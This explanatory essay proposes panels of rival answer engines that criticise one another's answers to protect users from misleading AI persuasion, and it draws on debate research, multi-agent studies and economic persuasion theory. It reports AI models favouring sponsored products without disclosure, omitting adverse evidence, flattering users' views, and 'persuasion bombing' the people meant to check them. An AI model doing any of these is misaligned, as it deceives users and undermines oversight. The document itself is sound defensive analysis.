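# Answer engines that check one another as a defence against persuasive AI

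## Answer engines, persuasion and the idea of rival checkers

An answer engine is an AI system that replies to a question with one composed answer, often after searching the web. ChatGPT is one, and so is the feature that writes a summary above many of Google's search results. Their answers can mislead, sometimes through error and sometimes because somebody gains from a slant, and a user who reads only the answer has little to compare it with. One proposed defence is to put the same question to several engines, have them criticise one another's answers, and show the user the objections. Such a group of engines is a panel, and an engine that checks another's answer is a critic. A judge then decides between the answer and the critique. The judge is usually the user, but can be another person or a separate model.

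### From a list of links to one answer

*User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, defines traditional search as returning a ranked list of links for the user to visit. Newer tools, called answer engines, write the answer themselves. Ofcom's discussion paper *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) covers both chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI summaries such as Google's AI Overviews, which appear on the results page of an ordinary search.

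The difference between a list of search results and a composed answer matters most where sources disagree. Someone who searches for advice on back surgery may get a hospital's page, a patients' forum, a newspaper story and a review of the trials, and can see that they conflict. The list was never neutral, because its ranking influences which pages people open. But with a composed answer, one system has picked the sources, weighed them and written the conclusion in a single voice, and the reader can't see what it left out.

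Links under the answer help only the people who open them. The think tank interface reports a Pew Research Center finding that users were almost half as likely to click a search link when an AI Overview was present. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) notes that Pew did not establish that the summaries caused the drop. Perhaps people see summaries mostly on questions where they never meant to read much.

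*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early answer engine, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browsed the web and cited what it found. The model made false statements less often than plain GPT-3, but the paper warned that people might rely on its answers too much because they looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. The answers also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. In one test, WebGPT was asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, and it replied that the power of thought can indeed make a wish come true.

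Ofcom lists similar risks. In the summary by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, answers lose context and obscure their sources, the engines' conversational manner leads users to trust them too much, and engines agree too readily with users' existing views (sycophancy). Ofcom also lists jailbreaking, in which users coax dangerous information out of an engine, but that is a separate problem that rival checkers would do little to solve.

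Answer engines now have very large audiences. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In October 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, put its Gemini app above 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google said in June that AI Overviews had passed 2.5 billion monthly users, according to EconoTimes. These figures can't be added together, because they cover different periods and count many of the same people. Still, a consistent slant in any one of these products would reach more readers than any newspaper has.

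A panel also needs rival answer engines, and several already exist. TahawulTech's *AI search practices are taking off in the UK* cites Ofcom figures showing that ChatGPT had 252 million UK visits in August 2025, and that visits to Gemini, Claude and Perplexity had at least doubled within a year, though from much smaller bases.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the misleading answer

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly, as when a doctor explains a scan, or unfairly, as a fraudster does. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in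 ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but a system can also manipulate without deceiving, for instance by playing on someone's emotions to get them to act.

The same team concedes that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. A critic asked to judge whether an answer was "manipulative" would face this difficulty constantly.

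It is easier to ask what the user ends up believing. A misleading answer is one that leaves the user with a false belief, through false statements, omission or framing. This definition does not depend on motive or technique, so an honest mistake counts. So does an answer that reasons well from incomplete facts. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves give the example of sound arguments that persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody has mentioned the child's allergy. The definition does exclude some manipulation. A chatbot that guilt-trips a lonely user into staying online may never create a false belief, and a panel that checks answers has no obvious way to catch it.

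An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a user asks whether a herbal sleep remedy works and gets this reply: "In a 2019 trial of 120 adults, people who took the remedy fell asleep 14 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. Participants reported no serious side effects. Pharmacies sell it without a prescription." Suppose also that five larger trials have since found no benefit. The user now believes that the remedy works. A fact-checker who checked each line would find nothing to correct, because the problem is that the reply omits the later trials. To catch the omission, a critic needs to know about those trials or look for them.

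In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. They pointed out that citing a study can convince a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They also found that a quotation can support a false answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of one version's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative.

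### From debate to filters

The idea of using one AI to expose another's faults predates answer engines. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a problem in training. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge the systems' output, and this breaks down when the output is too complicated for a person to judge. A second system could point out the flaws. But a claimed flaw can itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so it needs an objection too, and so on. The paper therefore proposes a full debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

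Both citation projects then took up this idea. The WebGPT team noticed that their training method rewarded references that raters would find convincing, even if these didn't represent the evidence fairly, and suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. Menick and colleagues proposed an adversarial agent that would find quotations that contradict the answer. For the sleep remedy, such an agent would look for the five trials.

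Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, was among the people the WebGPT team thanked for suggesting their project. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman to describe a wider threat. Barnes argues that persuasion is unusually easy to train for, because a developer can ask paid raters whether a conversation convinced them, whereas checking that an explanation is correct takes an expert. A company could also cause harm without intending to, since a system trained on customers' approval will tend to tell them what they want to hear.

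Barnes was cautious about how persuasive AI would be. She thought the evidence for existing persuasion techniques was mixed, and she expected few easy tricks because evolution should have selected against people whom strangers could easily manipulate. She worried more that AI companions, tutors and assistants could spend far more time in personal conversation than human persuaders can. Long exposure to them might influence someone much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse would.

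One of Barnes's scenarios is close to today's answer engines. An assistant gives reliable help on everyday matters, where users can tell whether it is right, so they start to trust it on matters where they cannot tell and let it filter their news. Barnes gave this a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-range strategic plans, but called her numbers "very made-up". If trust earned on easy questions carries over to hard ones, a good record for accuracy would make an occasional slant effective.

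At the extreme she imagined ideologies that no longer lose members, isolated communities unable to cooperate, or stable authoritarian rule. She thought the threat perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, but still large enough to work on, and she listed four points at which to intervene:

1. Keep highly persuasive AI from becoming common, by not building it or by limiting the time people spend with it.
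2. Learn to distinguish systems that manipulate from systems that inform, and have society ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them.
3. Build AI that can distinguish manipulative from informative content at scale, and let individuals use it to filter what they read and watch.
4. Give people other aids, such as ways to verify that they are talking to a human, or training in critical thinking.

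Barnes was most hopeful about identifying manipulative systems and about personal filters, which she wanted in wide use before persuasion became powerful. She thought it would be hard to keep persuasive AI rare when so many people were excited about building powerful systems, and she doubted that critical thinking lessons would scale.

### From one filter to several rivals

A filter's weakness is that whoever controls it decides what the user hears, and so is well placed to persuade them. Barnes described this danger in a pessimistic scenario where technology companies deploy automated replies to disinformation and keep adjusting them until they work on readers. The result is hard to distinguish from persuasion towards whatever the approved experts think. She similarly complained that Facebook's fact-checks offered few good arguments beyond appeals to expertise, and noted that posts suggesting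 a laboratory origin for COVID-19 had been taken down.

With rival checkers, users don't have to trust a single filter. Several engines answer a question, each checks the others' answers for errors and omissions, and users see the objections, with reasons, when they ask. For the sleep remedy, it is enough for one engine to mention the five trials. But the company behind a rival engine may profit from inventing a competitor's mistake as well as from exposing a real one, so competition alone doesn't make the objections reliable.

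A critic of this kind challenges an AI's reasoning and evidence on behalf of a user who may not know enough to do so. It need not accuse anyone of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, distinguishes users who challenge an AI's reasoning or evidence from users who ask outright whether it is manipulating them.

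Having answer engines check one another for a user differs from using debate to train a model. In the 2018 debate proposal, the judge's verdicts serve to improve the model, and Irving and colleagues say that there is no need to run the debate after training, so the user just gets an answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) accordingly places debate within scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker evaluator can supervise a stronger model. The two uses are easy to confuse, since *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the same proposal as a way to get advice safely from very capable AI. But they fail differently. A few random misjudgements among thousands of training debates may have little effect on the model, while every misjudgement in a panel of answer engines leaves a user misled.

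Panels also resemble a technique for raising accuracy, in which several copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise them, often until they agree. This can remove random errors, but the user receives only a single final answer and doesn't see any disagreement that came before it. The copies also share their training and owner, so if the owner has trained the model to favour a product, every copy will favour it and they will agree immediately.

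### Two claims to test

The case for a panel rests on two claims. The first is that critics find misleading answers without flagging too many sound ones, because users will learn to ignore a warning that appears on everything. The second is that users who see the critique end up with more accurate beliefs than users who see the answer alone.

Either claim can hold while the other fails. Critics might find the missing trials every time, but users might ignore the critiques. Or users might accept every critique, including the bad ones. Even if both claims hold in part, the panel would correct only the false beliefs that critics flag and users then give up. If critics flagged seven misleading answers in ten, and half the users who had believed those answers changed their minds, the panel would correct 35 false beliefs in every hundred. The net benefit would be smaller, because false alarms would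 lead some users to reject sound answers.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) raised open questions about debate that are closely related to both claims. They asked whether telling the truth stays easier than lying when statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

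The second claim also assumes that somebody knows which beliefs are true. A reader who commented on Barnes's essay thought this would be hardest in philosophy, where experimenters can easily ask people whether an argument persuaded them, but nobody can say with confidence what makes an explanation correct. Menick and colleagues had a similar worry about contested questions. They wrote that an adversarial agent can point out that a claim is contentious, but they expected a proper answer to need research well beyond that. Experimenters can score beliefs most easily on questions with known answers, and many of the questions people most want to persuade one another about don't have known answers.

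## How a panel of answer engines would work

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take a certain sleep supplement every night. Engine A belongs to a company that earns a commission on sales of the supplement. It answers, "Yes, for most healthy adults. In an eight-week trial of 200 people, side effects were no more common than with a placebo. The supplement isn't habit-forming, and you can buy it without a prescription." The answer leaves out a six-month trial of 600 people, in which 6% of those taking the supplement developed abnormal liver tests, compared with 1% of those taking a placebo.

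The supplement and both trials are invented, but engines already have commercial reasons to leave things out. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google brought advertising to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models book flights, with a mild instruction to favour certain airlines. In more than half of trials, 18 of the models recommended a sponsored flight over one that cost about half as much. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in only 28% of trials, but in a related test it usually didn't disclose the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues list hiding a sponsored product's flaw as one of seven conflicts of interest, although the flaw in their tests was a high price, not a health risk.

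A panel would try to recover the missing trial in eight steps.

### 1. Choose engines that differ

If several engines make the same mistake, none of them flags it, and their agreement reassures the user. Whoever assembles the panel should therefore look for engines that differ in developer, training, search index and funding.

A panel's engines are less likely to share errors if they come from different developers, but the benefit is limited. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from the same company tend to give the same wrong answers, and that the more accurate models make similar mistakes even when their developers differ. Picking the three best engines on the market therefore doesn't provide three independent opinions. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between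 the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

For the supplement, the search index matters most, because an engine that never retrieves the six-month trial can't report it. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 websites each system cited most and found that AI Overviews shared 68% with ordinary Google results but only 24% with Search GPT. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources returned for each query and found only about 18% overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary results. The findings are compatible because two systems can rely on the same websites overall and still pick different pages for a given question. Overlap was lowest for questions about products and services, which is encouraging for a shopper. But *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI engines rely on a small set of shared sources for niche subjects, which could include an obscure supplement.

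Different sources can also be equally bad. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) put 180 questions about dietary supplements to each of three modes of Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. About 73% of its citations were to blogs, sales sites, social media and other unverified sources. Engines have improved since then, but two engines that relied on different sales sites would still make a poor panel.

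Funding matters because a sponsor can pay more than one engine. If the supplement's maker advertised on three engines run by three different companies, all three companies would have a motive to omit the liver results. In the example, Engine B is funded by subscriptions and has its own search index, and Engine C is publicly funded and runs on a third company's model.

### 2. Collect the answers separately

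All three engines answer before any of them sees another's answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 gave their verdicts at the same time, they agreed immediately on 66% of the disputes. The figure rose to nearly 90% when GPT-4.1 saw Claude's verdict before giving its own, and fell to about 40% when the order was reversed. Someone who saw only the final agreement couldn't tell how much of it was due to the order in which the models answered.

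Asking engines to think for themselves after reading a rival's answer may not be enough. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates among three copies of a small open model, and repeated this with three different models. When a copy was about to change its answer, they made it answer before it had written any reasoning of its own. In 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, it gave the same new answer that it would later have reached. When copies reconsidered alone, without reading one another, the figure was 13% to 35%. Much of the reasoning that followed a peer's message was therefore written after the copy had decided on its answer.

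Engine B's separate answer reports the six-month trial and advises against nightly use without medical advice. Engine C's search missed that trial, and its answer says that short-term use looks safe but nobody has studied long-term use. To save computation, a panel could stop here when the answers agree and continue only when they conflict. It would miss any error that all the engines share, but it would still catch Engine A's error.

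### 3. Split each answer into claims and look for what is missing

A critic that judges an answer as a whole can easily miss one bad sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method called Claimify that divides an answer into statements a checker can test one at a time. It first selects the sentences that contain something verifiable and drops opinion. It then sets aside any sentence whose meaning is ambiguous even in context. Finally, it breaks the remaining sentences into separate claims and adds, in brackets, any context a claim needs to stand alone.

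The context added to a claim can change the verdict on it. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a podcast guest named John Smith supports government regulation of electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of something else and wrongly mark the claim false. In the supplement example, missing context could instead make a claim look better supported than it is. "Yes, for most healthy adults" could become "the supplement is safe for most healthy adults", which an eight-week trial partly supports. The full claim is "the supplement is safe for most healthy adults [to take every night]", which eight weeks of data can't establish.

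As with the herbal sleep remedy, checking claims one by one won't reveal an omission, so the critic also has to ask what the answer leaves out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that mislead by omission. A checker can compare a preview with the full article, but an engine's answer has no full version, so the critic has to do its own search. It can start from the separate answers produced in the previous step, since Engine B's answer includes a trial that Engine A's doesn't.

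A checklist can direct the search. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight kinds of omission in news:

- background information
- the complexity of an issue
- comparative data
- possible consequences
- who is responsible
- how severe a risk is
- other people's viewpoints
- political motives

For a health question, the obvious places to look for omissions are comparisons, consequences and severity. But accurate news also omits things, and it simplified complex issues more often than misinformation did. Every short answer leaves things out, so a critic that flagged each gap would flag every answer. Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict on a claim. Critics could similarly flag an omission only if the missing fact would change what the user concludes. The liver results would change that conclusion, but the supplement's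 country of manufacture probably wouldn't.

### 4. Have the engines criticise one another

Each engine now reads the other answers and writes a critique of each. It quotes any passage it disputes, states its objection and gives a source. The instructions should also allow it to report that it found nothing wrong, because an engine that must always object will invent objections.

Quoting the passage stops a critic from attacking a claim that the answer never made. Quoting is harder when the fault is an omission, but the critic can quote the sentence that leaves the false impression. Engine B quotes "side effects were no more common than with a placebo" and cites the six-month trial. Engine C also criticises Engine A's answer for not warning that the supplement interacts with blood thinners, and links to a medical page. That page never mentions the supplement. Engine C's criticism is a false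 alarm, because the answer didn't need that warning.

Ordinary software can catch some false alarms before anybody reads them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stop asking large language models to verify large language*, argues for using fixed rules wherever a question has a definite answer and a model's judgment only for the rest. A program can confirm that the quoted passage appears in Engine A's answer, that the link opens, and that the page contains the supplement's name. Engine C's critique fails the last check. Liu and colleagues found such failures in Copilot's 2023 answers, 10% of which contained at least one citation that didn't support the claim attached to it. The program can't tell whether the six-month trial was a good one, so Engine B's critique still needs a judge.

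### 5. Let the criticised engine reply or concede

Critics can be wrong or incomplete, and the criticised engine often has the best reason to point this out. Engine A correctly replies that the six-month trial used twice the dose on the label, which Engine B's critique left out. Without this reply, the correction to Engine A's misleading answer would itself have been somewhat misleading.

Engine A could also have conceded, since models can change their answers after reading one another's. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found, mainly with five GPT-4o agents, that these changes help more often than they harm when one of the other agents has the correct answer. But in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 revised its initial verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while its opponents revised theirs in 28% to 41%. Answering separately keeps an engine from copying the others,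 but it may also make some engines less likely to revise their answers.

The reply should be short and go to the judge, and the engines should not keep talking until they agree. Batra and colleagues measured what long exchanges do to independence. If ρ is the correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. That gives three when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and one when they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had first disagreed, the three were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Agents that reconsidered for twelve rounds without reading one another were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Engines from different companies may hold on to more of their independence than copies of one model do, but a single round of replies avoids most of the risk.

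A length limit also protects a human judge. MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a model defends its output with escalating rhetoric until the person who is supposed to check it gives in. The panel could restrict Engine A to a short reply disputing the quoted objection or its source.

### 6. Let a judge decide

The judge reads the disputed passage, the critique and the reply, and then upholds the objection, rejects it or leaves it open. Without the third option, a judge who can't tell who is right would have to guess.

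Users are the best judges of what they want to know and have the final say on what they believe, but few who need the panel would know enough about liver tests and trial doses to settle the supplement dispute. A pharmacist would judge it better but would be too slow and expensive for most questions. A separate model is fast and cheap. However, Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, and that it can grade models from its own developer especially leniently. The judge should therefore come from a company with no engine on the panel.

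The panel should also hide the engines' names from a model judge. When Batra and colleagues changed only the label on a text, models gave the text considerably more weight if it was labelled as their own earlier response.

In the example, the judge rejects Engine C's objection and upholds Engine B's, with the dose added. The user asked about taking the supplement every night, and Engine A's answer presented eight weeks of evidence as conclusive.

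### 7. Decide how much to show the user

A panel can show its result as a flag, a short note or the whole exchange. A flag on Engine A's answer is quick to read, but it gives the user no reason to change their mind. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to take sponsored titles, 61.2% did, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked such titles near the top. Warning people and adding a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot figure to 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant drop.

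This is weaker evidence against flags than it looks, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so people who ignored the label made no mistake. But a label that identifies a motive leaves users to guess whether the motive did any harm. A note can include that information: "This answer leaves out a six-month trial in which 6% of people taking the supplement developed abnormal liver tests, against 1% on placebo. The trial used twice the labelled dose."

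The full exchange lets a careful user see why the judge upheld one objection and rejected another, but three engines produce three answers, six critiques and three replies, so the sensible design is to show the note and put the rest behind a link. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on preparing for advanced AI, proposes similar layers for marking up web pages: a subtle underline, a one-line explanation on hover, and the evidence on a click. Readers could also hide categories of flag that they find useless.

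### 8. Keep a record

Being caught in one omission does little harm to Engine A's owner, but with a record kept across questions, the engine could lose users or its place on the panel. The record has to count false alarms as well as misleading answers. Otherwise, engines could flag everything their rivals wrote without penalty. Engine A should also lose less standing for conceding a fair objection than for disputing it and losing, or engines would have little reason to concede.

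Forethought outlines a tracker of this kind for public figures and organisations. It would collect their past statements, sample specific claims, check them against primary sources and add up the scores by topic. Scores by topic suit a panel because Engine A may be excellent on tax law but unreliable on anything its owner sells. Forethought also suggests "flip tests", which change only the organisation named in a question and check whether the answer changes. A tester could ask Engine A about two supplements with the same trial record, only one of which pays commission.

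A record built solely from the panel's own verdicts could count a correct objection as a false alarm. This would happen to Engine B if Engines A and C and the judge all shared an error. Someone outside the panel therefore needs to check a sample of cases, including answers that no critic flagged.

An engine's reputation can also mislead, even when it is deserved. In Batra and colleagues' tests, describing a source as having a strong or poor track record changed models' answers more than describing it as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. It is sensible to give track record more weight than status, but a well-regarded critic's rare bad objection would then carry extra weight too. It is safer to use track records to choose the engines but withhold them from the judge who rules on a particular dispute.

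### What it costs

With k engines, the panel needs k answers, k(k − 1) critiques, k replies and one judgment:

k + k(k − 1) + k + 1 = k² + k + 1

A panel of three engines needs 13 model calls, and a panel of five needs 31. Fourteen of the 18 extra calls are critiques, because every engine criticises every other. Adding an engine that shares the others' index and errors therefore adds many calls but no new information.

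Forethought estimated in December 2025 that 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output from a high-quality model cost roughly 1 to 10 cents. If each call produced that much, a question would cost 13 cents to $1.30 with three engines and 31 cents to $3.10 with five. These totals include no separate calls for splitting the answer into claims, because each critic would do that while writing its critique. Splitting the answer with Claimify instead would add as many as three short calls per sentence.

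As a panel adds engines, its cost grows faster than the user's wait. The engines can write all their answers at the same time, then all their critiques, then all their replies, so the user waits for four rounds of calls whether the panel has three engines or five.

Checking only the answer the user will read cuts the most calls. The other engines still answer first, but each then writes only one critique, followed by a single reply and a single judgment. With k engines, this takes 2k + 1 calls, or seven for three engines and eleven for five. It would work just as well for the supplement user, as long as Engine A's answer was the one on the screen. The panel could also run only when users ask for it, or only on questions about health, money or law.

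### Three ways to set it up

Somebody has to choose the critics, and that person or company could choose lenient ones. Three set-ups put the choice in different hands.

| Set-up | Who chooses the critics | Who pays | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product that queries several engines | The company that runs the product | The company or its subscribers | Questions put to that product |
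| A checker that the user controls | The user, starting from the maker's defaults | The user | Whatever the user reads with the checker on |
| Public notes attached to answers | No one in advance: many can write notes, and readers' ratings select them | The platform or the note writers | Answers that many people see |

A single product is the easiest to use, and some products already do part of the job. The company that runs it can send the question to every engine at once, keep the answers separate and store the record. But the company then controls what users see, as a single engine did before. If it earns commission on the supplement, it can drop Engine B from health questions, and users will see only two engines, neither of which objects to nightly use. The company would need to publish how it picks its critics, and preferably let outsiders test the choice.

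A checker that works for the user removes that conflict, at least in principle. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough companion note about tools for personal decisions, describes "guardian angels" that warn people who are about to do something they may regret, and "deep briefings" that lay out the considerations behind a decision. For the supplement, the checker would see Engine A's answer, consult Engines B and C, and warn the user of any problems before they bought anything. Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate their users. Most people keep default settings, so the checker's maker would in practice choose which engines check the answers most people get.

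The simplest checker is a prompt from the user. Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsored-flight test but had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table. Across ten open models, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. This method suits cases where the model already has both flights and their prices and only has to compare them. Someone asking about the supplement would have to know to ask for a row on long-term liver effects. Prompting also depends on the user suspecting something. In Salvi and colleagues' unlabelled persuasion condition, only 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias, so a checker that users have to open themselves would go unused in most of the cases it is meant for.

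An always-on checker first has to reach people. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) invited objections to the 2025 sketches, and the commenter mako yass replied that browser extensions almost never catch on. Even ad blockers, which would benefit nearly everyone, reach only about 30% of internet users by the commenter's figure. Another commenter suggested making the checker a plugin for AI assistants, but conceded that the registries where people find plugins still leave most of the distribution problem unsolved. An AI company would also have to decide whether to list a tool designed to find fault with its answers.

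Public notes don't require each user to install or pay for a panel. An existing example is Community Notes on X, where people write corrections to posts and a note appears if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought's "community notes for everything" would extend this to the whole web. AI systems would write most of the notes, each with a link to a longer report. A classifier would predict which notes a broad consensus of readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear before readers had rated it. Their ratings would then be used to check the classifier's predictions. A note on a short post would cost 1 to 10 cents, a trivial amount per reader once thousands of people have read it.

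Forethought's "rhetoric highlighting" is meant to catch smaller faults, such as selective quotation, loaded language and citations that don't support the text. The software would break a text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the cited passages and other background, and run classifiers for different kinds of rhetorical trick. It would then estimate how much each one matters and show the reader only the most useful flags. In Engine A's answer, it might flag "no more common than with a placebo" as selective. Running it separately for each reader would cost far more than notes. Forethought's deliberately generous estimate is five model calls for each of the 600 sentences someone reads in an hour, or three million tokens, at a cost of between one dollar and several hundred.

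Both designs fit posts and articles better than answer engines. Thousands of people read the same post, whereas Engine A may word its answer differently for each user and show it to nobody else. Notes could still work on the AI summary that appears above the results of a common search. For private conversations, notes would have to attach to a recurring claim, such as "this supplement is safe to take every night", and software would have to recognise the claim however the engine worded it.

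Ratings create a different problem, because readers can say whether a note helped them but most can't tell whether a liver trial was sound. Note-writing bots trained on the ratings could therefore learn only to please readers. Requiring agreement across political camps guards against partisan notes, but not against mistakes that both camps find plausible. Ratings also need many readers, and Mako yass doubted that annotations on most pages would ever attract enough for votes to settle. He preferred to show people notes from others they already trust, but users would then again be choosing their critics, through the people they trust.

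## Economic theory of competing persuaders

The case for a panel depends on engines with different owners bringing out facts that a single engine would leave out. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the conditions under which rival persuaders do this. In their models, the number of persuaders matters less than whether their interests conflict and how well the listener understands them.

### How one persuader profits without lying

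In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who supplies information and a receiver who has to act on it. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule for what to report in each case. The receiver knows the rule and revises their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The sender can still benefit by choosing what to reveal.

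Their example is a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty defendants in every hundred are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. A judge who hears nothing acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts 30. But the prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise investigation, one that points to all 30 guilty defendants and also to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it points to is then guilty with probability

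30 / (30 + 30) = 1/2

which is just enough for a judge who convicts when the odds are even. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, although the judge knows that only 30 defendants are guilty. The judge's verdicts are right in 70 cases (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), no better than acquitting everyone without listening.

Engine A's answer about the sleep supplement works in a similar way. A harmless supplement would pass an eight-week trial, but one that slowly damages the liver might pass too. The user hears a "yes" backed by a true statement but learns little about whether nightly use is safe.

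### What a rival adds

Suppose the defendants also have a lawyer, who wants acquittals and can order further investigation. The lawyer looks again at the 60 people the prosecutor pointed to, clears the 30 innocent ones, and so wins 30 more acquittals. Whenever the judge is unsure about someone, one side or the other can win more verdicts by revealing more, so the process ends only when the judge knows whether each defendant is guilty. Adding a second prosecutor instead may change nothing, because both prosecutors want the 60 convictions and neither has a reason to look again at the innocent people among them.

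Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) showed in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that, under fairly general conditions, more competition among senders tends to increase the information revealed. One condition is that each sender can tie its investigation to a rival's as closely as it likes, as a lawyer does by re-examining exactly the people a prosecutor pointed to. This is a reason to have answer engines read and check one another's answers rather than just collect several answers side by side.

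Competition among persuaders doesn't always lead to full disclosure. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender promotes its own proposal and decides how much to reveal about its quality. Senders disclose more as their number grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

Some laboratory evidence supports the basic prediction. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a game with one sender to a game in which two competing senders revealed information publicly, one after the other. Single senders used imprecise signals, much as the theory predicts, and receivers followed their suggestions. Two senders together revealed more than a single sender did.

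All these models assume a receiver who reasons well. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, had already examined what happens when the receiver doesn't. In their model, the parties supply verifiable information, which they can withhold but can't forge. A sophisticated and well-informed receiver may not need competition at all. If a seller could have shown a long-term trial and didn't, such a receiver assumes the worst, so the seller does better to show it. But a receiver who has never thought about liver damage won't notice that the liver results are missing.

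Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between persuaders isn't generally enough for listeners who are unsophisticated or poorly informed. It can make up for a listener's ignorance if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whoever loses from a false impression then has a reason to correct it. People who need a panel of answer engines are mostly poorly informed about their question, so the panel depends heavily on the engines having opposed interests.

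### A market of misaligned engines

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, applied this theory to AI models whose makers each want something different from what the user wants. They asked when competition among such models would serve the user as well as a single perfectly aligned engine, meaning one that wants exactly what the user wants. Their game has four steps:

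1. Each company fixes a rule for how its engine replies at any point in any conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release.
2. The user, who knows these rules, decides how to question the engines and how to act on what they say.
3. A case comes up. The user sees some of the facts and the engines see others.
4. The user talks to each engine privately and then acts. That action and the true state of the world determine what the user and each company gain.

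The user can essentially consult a panel by putting one question to every engine and then asking the other engines to criticise the most promising answer. The companies are in a Nash equilibrium when none could gain by changing its own engine while the others kept theirs unchanged.

The results rest on a condition called market alignment. Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from action a when the true state is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be company i's benefit. There have to be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

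| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the companies' interests has to match the user's interests to within ε, apart from a constant. No single company's interests need to match, and the user doesn't have to know the weights.

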